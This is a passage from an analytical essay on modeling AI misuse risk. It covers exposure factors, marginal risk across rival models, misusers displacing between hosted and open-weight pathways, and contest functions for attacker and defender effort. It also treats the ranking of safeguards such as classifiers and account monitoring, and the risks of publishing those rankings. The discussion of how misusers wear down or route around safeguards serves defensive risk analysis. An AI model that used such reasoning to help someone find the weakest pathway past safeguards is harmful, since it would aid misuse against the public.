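A successor from July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), also accounts for how a company releases its model. It multiplies the additional harm from AI by an exposure factor, which equals 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public API. The factor is lower if the company restricts access to approved customers, and can exceed 1 for open weights, which users can copy and modify.

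Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion of additional damage a year. To keep this below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. They chose the inputs themselves to illustrate the method, and they recommend treating the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

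The exposure factor has the same weakness as the access probability, because it describes one model at a time. Suppose a rival's public model would add $40 billion of damage if attackers used it instead. If everyone shut out of the restricted model moved to the rival's, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to about $40 billion, not to $1 billion. The paper adds up the damage from separate pathways, but says that a mature risk model should use an attack tree to represent how the pathways depend on each other.

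Its treatment of biological attacks comes closer to this. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker can complete some stages by more than one route, and they combine the routes with an OR gate. If two routes had success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the stage would succeed with probability 0.44, and closing the better route would lower that to 0.2. An analyst who had listed only the better route would expect closing it to stop the attack.

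### When a rival's safeguards are weaker

AI companies have recognized that their safeguards achieve less if other companies lack similar ones. Anterola and colleagues quote the safety frameworks of three companies. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". Google DeepMind expects its framework to reduce risk to society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection. OpenAI accounts for other developers by considering marginal risk, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) defines as how much a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach.

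In the three-pathway example, attempts through the hosted model contribute 0.32 of the total risk of 0.37. The hosted model's marginal risk is only 0.08, because without it the 80% who use it would switch to an open-weight model and the total risk would be 0.29. If a rival's better open-weight model raised the success probability on pathway 2 to 0.50, the total risk would be 0.48 and the hosted model's marginal risk would be zero.

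A marginal risk of zero justifies, at most, relaxing safeguards until misusers are as likely to succeed with the company's hosted model as with the rival's. If all misusers choose the best odds, the company could let the success probability on pathway 1 rise from 0.40 to 0.50 without increasing the risk. But switching the classifier off would raise that probability to 0.80 and the risk to 0.72. Even matching the rival's model increases the risk if some misusers never left the hosted one. If half of the 80% had stayed, it would add 0.04.

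Marginal risk also leaves out harm that several companies cause together. Suppose two hosted models each gave misusers a 0.40 probability of success, and the next best option gave them 0.10. Each company could correctly report a marginal risk of zero, because removing its model alone would leave misusers' probability of success at 0.40. Removing both models would reduce it by 0.30. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts weaker conditions, others will face pressure to match it, and they propose common minimum thresholds to prevent this.

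One partial solution is to compare a model with a fixed baseline, so that a competitor's release cannot make the model look safer. OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical risks compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as the baseline. But these comparisons don't show whether improving a safeguard today would reduce total harm or only move it elsewhere.

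### Which responses the misuse safety case includes

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues comes closer to modeling adaptation. In it, the developer measures how much safeguards delay misusers by paying a red team, testers who act as misusers, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The testers can approach the requests in any order, use other AI models, and buy methods found by others. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. Testers keep their accounts even if they behave suspiciously, but the developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban.

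The model then uses these curves to slow down a simulated novice. Suppose that a novice would make two useful requests a day without safeguards, and that getting past the safeguards adds a third of a day to each. Each request then takes five-sixths of a day instead of half a day, so in 30 days the novice makes 36 requests instead of 60. Their chance of success after 30 days is the same as it would have been after 18 days without safeguards.

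| Response to the safeguards | How the safety case treats it |
|---|---|
| Spending time on getting past them | Included, up to the time the novice was already willing to spend |
| Learning better methods from others | Included, because testing continues after release |
| Giving up partway | Included, when the novice's time runs out |
| Deciding not to start | Left out, because the number of attempts is fixed |
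| Making different requests | Left out of the simulated novice's behavior, though testers can choose the easiest requests |
| Moving to another model or pathway | Left out |

Continued testing matters because a safeguard can get weaker without the developer changing anything. Clymer and colleagues simulate a case in which somebody publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards at once. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, since novices need time to carry out an attack. The developer in the safety case promises to respond within one month, which would be too slow for harms that take only a few days.

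Leaving out other models does limited damage to the safety case, which is meant to show that one AI assistant does not add more than a certain amount of risk. A misuser who switches to another model no longer adds risk through this one. The omission matters if the company uses the same calculation to compare a better classifier with a measure that works on every pathway, because the calculation ignores displacement to other models.

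Testers face a similar problem within the assistant when a harm can be reached by many routes, because they cannot cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the tasks that should be easiest to get help with, such as malware tasks that closely resemble legitimate work. If testers fail to get help with these, misusers will probably fail to get help with the others too.

### Working harder on the same pathway

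Misusers who stay on a pathway can respond to a better safeguard by putting in more effort. Economists describe such struggles with a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning from the efforts of both:

**Attacker's probability of success** = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Dᵐ)

Here A is the attacker's effort, D is the defender's, and m measures how much a difference in effort matters. If m is 0, effort makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If m is very large, the side with slightly more effort almost always wins. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, uses this function in place of the fixed threats common in earlier reliability research.

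With m = 1 and equal efforts, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling D cuts the success rate to 1/3, and then doubling A restores it to 1/2. With m = 2, doubling D cuts the rate from 1/2 to 1/5, but doubling A still restores it to 1/2, because only the ratio of the efforts matters.

Suppose the classifier's miss probability of 0.5 came from a test in which the two efforts were equal, with m = 1. The company then doubles its effort, and the miss probability falls to 1/3. Pathway 1 would now succeed with probability 0.27, slightly less than the 0.30 on pathway 2. If the misusers on pathway 1 stayed there with the same effort, the risk would fall from 0.37 to 0.26. If they all switched to pathway 2, it would fall to 0.29. If they all stayed and doubled their effort, it would remain at 0.37.

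A measured failure rate therefore applies only to a stated level of effort. AI developers face the same issue when they test what a model can do. Anterola and colleagues report that models' success at a simulated 32-step network attack keeps rising as testers let them process more text, by up to 59% when the budget grows from 10 million to 100 million tokens (units of text). They therefore fix the budget at 100 million tokens in their proposed threshold for hacking ability. A model that fails every time at that budget might succeed at a larger one.

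Defenses generally do worse against testers who adapt than against fixed test sets, and the testers' skill matters too. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that even when experts did not adapt to a model's responses, they uncovered roughly ten times as many serious failures in the weaker models as a random search did.

An analyst could estimate m by testing a safeguard at several levels of effort. If doubling the testers' effort raised the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.5, the odds of failure would rise from 1/4 to 1, a factor of 4, or 2², so m would be 2. Hausken regards both m and the form of the function as empirical questions. The formula implies that any effort succeeds when there is no defense. That is plausible for getting past a classifier, but not for a whole attack, which can fail for many other reasons.

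Misusers will not always match the company's effort, because effort has a cost. In Hausken's model, the attacker maximizes the value of success times its probability, minus the cost of the effort. Both sides choose at the same time in that model, but the calculation is simpler if the attacker sees the defense before choosing. With m = 1, the attacker's best effort is then √(V × D) − D, where V is the value of success measured in units of effort. If this is zero or less, the attacker makes no attempt. The table uses V = 16.

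| Defense effort | Attacker's best effort | Probability of success | Prediction if the attacker's effort had stayed as in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

An attacker who is winning more than half the time responds to a better defense by working harder, so a prediction that holds effort fixed is too optimistic. Once the attacker is losing more than half the time, further improvements make them work less, and the prediction becomes too pessimistic. When the defense reaches 16, success is no longer worth any effort. The first improvements to a weak safeguard may therefore do less than the company's tests suggest, and later ones may do more, provided misusers have no other pathway.

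A single failure rate does not capture the value of safeguards that limit how many times a misuser can try. The hardened classifier misses one dangerous request in twenty. If tries were independent and carried no penalty, a misuser who made ten would have a 40% chance of getting past it. With account monitoring still missing four in five of those who got through, pathway 1 would succeed 32% of the time, and misusers would have no reason to leave it for the open-weight model. But if every blocked request carried a 20% chance of a permanent ban, a misuser who kept trying until they succeeded or were banned would have only a 21% chance of getting past the classifier. The fault tree's importance measures leave out this benefit because, in the tree, monitoring only catches people the classifier has missed.

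## What a ranking of safeguards means when probabilities respond

An AI company that understands how misusers adapt still has to decide what to improve. People tend to read a ranking of safeguards as the answer to three questions: which failure contributes most to the risk now, which single improvement would lower the risk most, and in what order to make several improvements.

In the three-pathway example, these questions can have three different answers. Suppose the company can lower the success probability of pathway 1 (the hosted model) to 0.04, lower that of pathway 2 (the open-weight model) to 0.03, or pay for the check that stops a quarter of attempts on every pathway. All three options cost the same, every misuser takes the best available pathway, and no misuser gives up.

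| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What contributes most to the risk now? | Pathway 1, with 86% of it |
| Which single improvement gains most? | The check, with 0.0925 |
| Which two improvements gain most together? | Hardening pathways 1 and 2, with 0.27 |

A company that bought the best single improvement first would choose the check. Its best second purchase would then be hardening pathway 1, which would leave a risk of about 0.22, compared with 0.10 if it had hardened both pathways instead. Recalculating the ranking after the first purchase doesn't prevent the worse result, because the company has already spent half its money on the check.

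### When the answers agree

The largest contributor to risk is the best one to improve if every improvement removes the same share of its target's contribution and changes nothing else. Fixing the share of misusers who take each pathway guarantees only the second condition. Removing a tenth of pathway 1's contribution of 0.32 would reduce risk by 0.032. Hardening pathway 2 to 0.03 would reduce risk by 0.0405, although that pathway contributes a seventh as much.

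The company can buy improvements in order of their separate gains if they cost the same and each one's gain doesn't depend on what else the company has bought. With fixed shares, the gains from hardening pathways 1 and 2 are independent in this way, so they add up to 0.3285 in either order. Gains from two improvements on the same pathway are not independent. Halving the classifier's miss probability gains 0.16, and so does halving that of account monitoring, but doing both gains only 0.24. The order of purchases can therefore matter even when nobody adapts, and it can also matter because misusers switch pathways.

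Engineers run into similar problems with machines. In *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) applied the usual procedure to a nuclear plant's airlock, which is to address the event with the highest risk reduction worth, recalculate and repeat. The top event was a valve failure with two possible remedies, and the procedure gave no way to choose between them. The next was a tank failure, whose only remedy was so expensive that spending the same money on several cheaper measures elsewhere might have reduced risk more.

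The valve's remedies also interacted. A calibration test cut the probability of failure tenfold at a cost of 30, and a sensor cut it a hundredfold at a cost of 40. Together they cut it ten-thousandfold for 60, whereas adding their costs and multiplying their effects would give a thousandfold cut for 70. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (2017), by the same researchers, reports that at several levels of spending, comparing whole sets of safety measures left considerably less risk in the airlock than following importance measures.

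A survey of AI experts also produced different rankings for measures alone and in combination. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures one at a time and then choose the ten that would work best together. Prohibiting high-stakes applications ranked higher in the combinations than on its own, while giving vetted researchers access to models ranked lower. Some of the difference may be due to how the questions were asked, since the experts rated each measure separately for four kinds of risk but chose one combination for all four.

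### How the order changes a safeguard's value

The next table shows what the company gains at each step if it hardens both pathways.

| Order | Gain from the first step | Gain from the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway 1, then pathway 2 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pathway 2, then pathway 1 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Hardening pathway 1 lowers the risk by 0.08 if misusers can still turn to an open-weight model (pathway 2), and by three times as much if pathway 2 is already hardened. The value of each safeguard therefore depends on the other defenses in place. The final risk is the same whichever pathway is hardened first, so the order matters only until the second step is complete. Until then, the risk is 0.29 if the company starts with pathway 1 and 0.34 if it starts with pathway 2. Starting with pathway 1 is also safer if the second step might never happen.

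Judging each safeguard separately can lead the company to reject both when it should buy both. Suppose hardening pathway 1 must cut risk by 0.12 to justify its price, and hardening pathway 2 must cut it by 0.10. Alone, they cut risk by only 0.08 and 0.03, so neither is worth buying. Together they cut it by 0.27, which is more than the 0.22 needed to justify buying both. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly warns that a group of components in a nuclear plant can be significant for risk even if no single component is.

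Epidemiologists face the same issue when they divide a disease among its causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites figures in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%. Counting smoking first leaves 10.0% for dust, but dust's share could be different if it were counted first.

Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020) explain in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* why the benefit of treating high blood pressure depends on whether people have already improved their diets. Better diets prevent some of the disease that treatment would have prevented, and they also change how many people have high blood pressure. The usual calculations account for the first effect but not the second. An analyst who hardens pathway 1 in a fault tree and keeps the old shares makes a similar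 mistake.

### What an average over orders is good for

An analyst who wants one number per safeguard can average its gain over every possible order of adding the safeguards. This average is the Shapley value, which SaferAI's researchers used to divide up the increase in damage from AI. It is (0.08 + 0.24) / 2 = 0.16 for hardening pathway 1 and (0.03 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.11 for hardening pathway 2.

The two values add up to the full gain of 0.27, so the method suits a company that has put both safeguards in place and wants to divide the credit or the cost between two teams. It treats the teams alike, so neither benefits from having finished last.

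But the company can't use these averages to decide what to buy next, because the gain from each step depends on what it has already bought. Before it has bought anything, hardening pathway 1 gains 0.08 and hardening pathway 2 gains 0.03. Once it has hardened pathway 1, hardening pathway 2 gains 0.19, not the average of 0.11. The averages also depend on which other measures are on the list. If the check is included, they become about 0.14 for hardening pathway 1, 0.09 for hardening pathway 2 and 0.07 for the check. The check ranks last, although it is the best choice for a company that can afford only one measure.

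Averaging over all orders makes more sense for machine failures, because parts fail in a random order, while a company chooses the order of its purchases. In 1975, Barlow and Proschan defined a component's importance as the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, showed that this probability equals the Shapley value if the components are equally likely to fail in any order and nobody repairs them.

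### What a ranking has to state

A number such as 0.08 for hardening pathway 1 means little unless the analyst also states which other defenses are in place, how misusers are assumed to respond, and how long they have to respond.

The other defenses include those of other organizations. If another organization hardened pathway 2, the gain from the company's classifier upgrade would rise from 0.08 to 0.24. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that the law required each measure and that companies carried it out well. Their results therefore suggest what regulators might require of every large provider, but do not show what one company would achieve by acting alone, when its misusers could go to a competitor.

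How misusers respond matters because the same upgrade gains 0.288 if they all stay on pathway 1 and 0.08 if they all leave. An analyst who doesn't state an assumption about this has usually assumed that they all stay.

Time matters because misusers need it to find an alternative and learn to use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long people without access to an AI model take to obtain an adequate substitute. If their chance of finding one is constant over time, the share who have one by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time needed. The same formula can describe misusers leaving a hardened pathway. T is then the average switching time, and about 63% have moved after T, 86% after 2T and 95% after 3T.

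If misusers take an average of one month to switch pathways, hardening pathway 1 is initially far better than the check, but its gain falls below the check's in just under three months. If they take an average of one year, this happens after nearly three years. The analyst also has to say whether a gain is measured on a particular date or over the whole period up to it. With an average switching time of one month and a steady number of attempts, hardening's cumulative gain stays above the check's for about 17 months because of its early lead.

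Commey notes that the constant chance is a simplification that rules out shocks affecting everyone at once. For example, the release of a much better open-weight model could move most of the misusers within days.

### Reporting a range of responses

Since nobody has measured the displacement fraction, d, for an AI safeguard, the analyst should report each safeguard's gain at several values of d and in the worst case. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly recommended that the experts who classify reactor components see sensitivity analyses and results from alternative methods. The committee also considers the change in total risk, when analysts can calculate it, a better basis for decisions than any importance measure. The table below uses that change for every column except the last.

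| Measure | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 1 | Worst-case importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harden pathway 1 | 0.288 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.10 |
| Check on every pathway | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.10 |
| Harden pathway 2 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0 |

Hardening pathway 2 ranks last in every column, so the analyst can mark its rank as firm for the company's next purchase. Hardening pathway 1 and the check swap ranks at a displacement fraction, d, just under 0.94 and tie in the worst case. The analyst should report them as the top two and give the value of d at which they swap. To choose between them, the company then needs to judge whether at least 6% of the misusers on pathway 1 will stay there.

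Hardening pathway 1 leads over 94% of the range, but this does not mean it has a 94% chance of being better. Such a share can depend heavily on how the analyst sets the ranges. Commey compares four ways of releasing a model under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 8% of the combinations when the assumptions varied over narrow ranges, and in 32% when they varied over wide ones. Commey does not treat the share as a probability.

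The success probabilities are uncertain too. Toppila and Salo (2012), in *Prioritizing Failure Events in Fault Tree Analysis Using Interval-valued Probability Estimates*, note that if a component fails 20 times in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its failure probability runs from 0.012 to 0.031. In the AI example, the ranking is most sensitive to the success probability of displaced misusers. If it were 0.35 instead of 0.30, the check would be better once 79% of them moved. If it were 0.25, hardening pathway 1 would be better even if all of them moved.

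The marks also have to change with the budget. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2019), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios*, compare sets of measures by the risk they leave at several times. They discard a set if another affordable one leaves no more risk at any of those times and less at one or more. A measure's core index is the share of the remaining sets that include it. The company can safely buy a measure with an index of 1 and reject one with an index of 0.

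In the AI example, the two points in time could be before any misuser has switched and after all of them have. With money for one measure, hardening pathway 1 is best at first and the check is best later, so each has a core index of 0.5, and hardening pathway 2 has an index of 0. With money for two measures, hardening both pathways is best at both times. Hardening pathway 2 then has an index of 1 and the check has an index of 0, even though hardening pathway 2 came last in the table however misusers responded.

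### Where fixed probabilities are right

Some harm from AI is accidental, with nobody trying to get around a safeguard. A model may give a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, or an AI agent may delete a company's records. Brown and Cox reject fixed probabilities for terrorism but accept them for earthquakes, tornadoes and engineered systems. Analysts can also use fixed probabilities for AI accidents, as long as users don't become less careful because they trust the safeguard.

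Fixed probabilities also suit careless or impulsive misuse, since people who lose interest after a refusal don't switch to another pathway. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who can look for substitutes, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. Safeguards on an open-weight model may therefore prevent some harm even if a skilled user can remove them. If people who give up after a refusal made up as little as a tenth of the misusers on pathway 1, hardening that pathway would gain more than the check would.

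Misusers with no alternative can't switch either, for instance while only the newest hosted models can carry out an attack. In the first days after a safeguard improves, hardly anyone has adapted, so the fixed-share prediction is nearly accurate for every kind of misuser, and a company that expects an attack within the week should use that prediction.

Fussell-Vesely importance also still describes the present correctly, no matter how misusers would respond to a better classifier. Investigators could use it to decide where to look for evidence of past misuse.

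An analyst could divide the risk into parts and apply fixed probabilities only where there is reason to expect that misusers won't switch. That reason can't come from the provider's own records, because they don't show why a person left.

### Publishing the ranking

A published ranking lets outsiders check a company's reasoning and lets governments and other companies see which measures would help everyone. It can also influence what misusers do, which can make its predictions come true or turn out wrong.

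The most obvious danger of publishing a ranking is that it shows misusers where to go. Suppose the company has hardened pathway 1, but half of the 80% of misusers who used it haven't realized that an open-weight model would now serve them better. The risk is 0.186. If the company then announces that pathway 2 is the most urgent to harden, and the rest of the group switches to it, the risk rises to 0.29. To make up for this, the announcement would have to persuade about 43% of the whole group to give up.

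Brown and Cox argue that a defender can reduce a threat by giving attackers credible information about its research and countermeasures, so that attacks no longer look worthwhile. In Bier's model, it is also better for attackers to be able to see the defenses. But a ranking is a poor deterrent because it draws attention to the weakest defenses as well as the strong ones. Publishing a ranking does the least damage when misusers already know their best pathway, or when the company has evened out its defenses so that no pathway stands out.

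Choosing which numbers to publish gives only limited protection. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip, writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguish how much risk falls if a component becomes perfectly reliable, which suits defenders, from how much risk rises if it breaks, which might interest a saboteur. But if failures are independent, anyone who knows one of these figures and the component's failure probability can calculate the other.

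Whether a ranking is safe to publish depends largely on how detailed it is. Uuk and colleagues could publish theirs safely because a misuser can learn almost nothing about how to succeed from categories such as independent audits and incident reporting. An AI company could likewise publish a ranking of broad types of safeguard, along with its method and its assumptions about how misusers respond. It should share each pathway's probability of success, and the identity of the best remaining pathway, only with governments and other developers who can help close that pathway.
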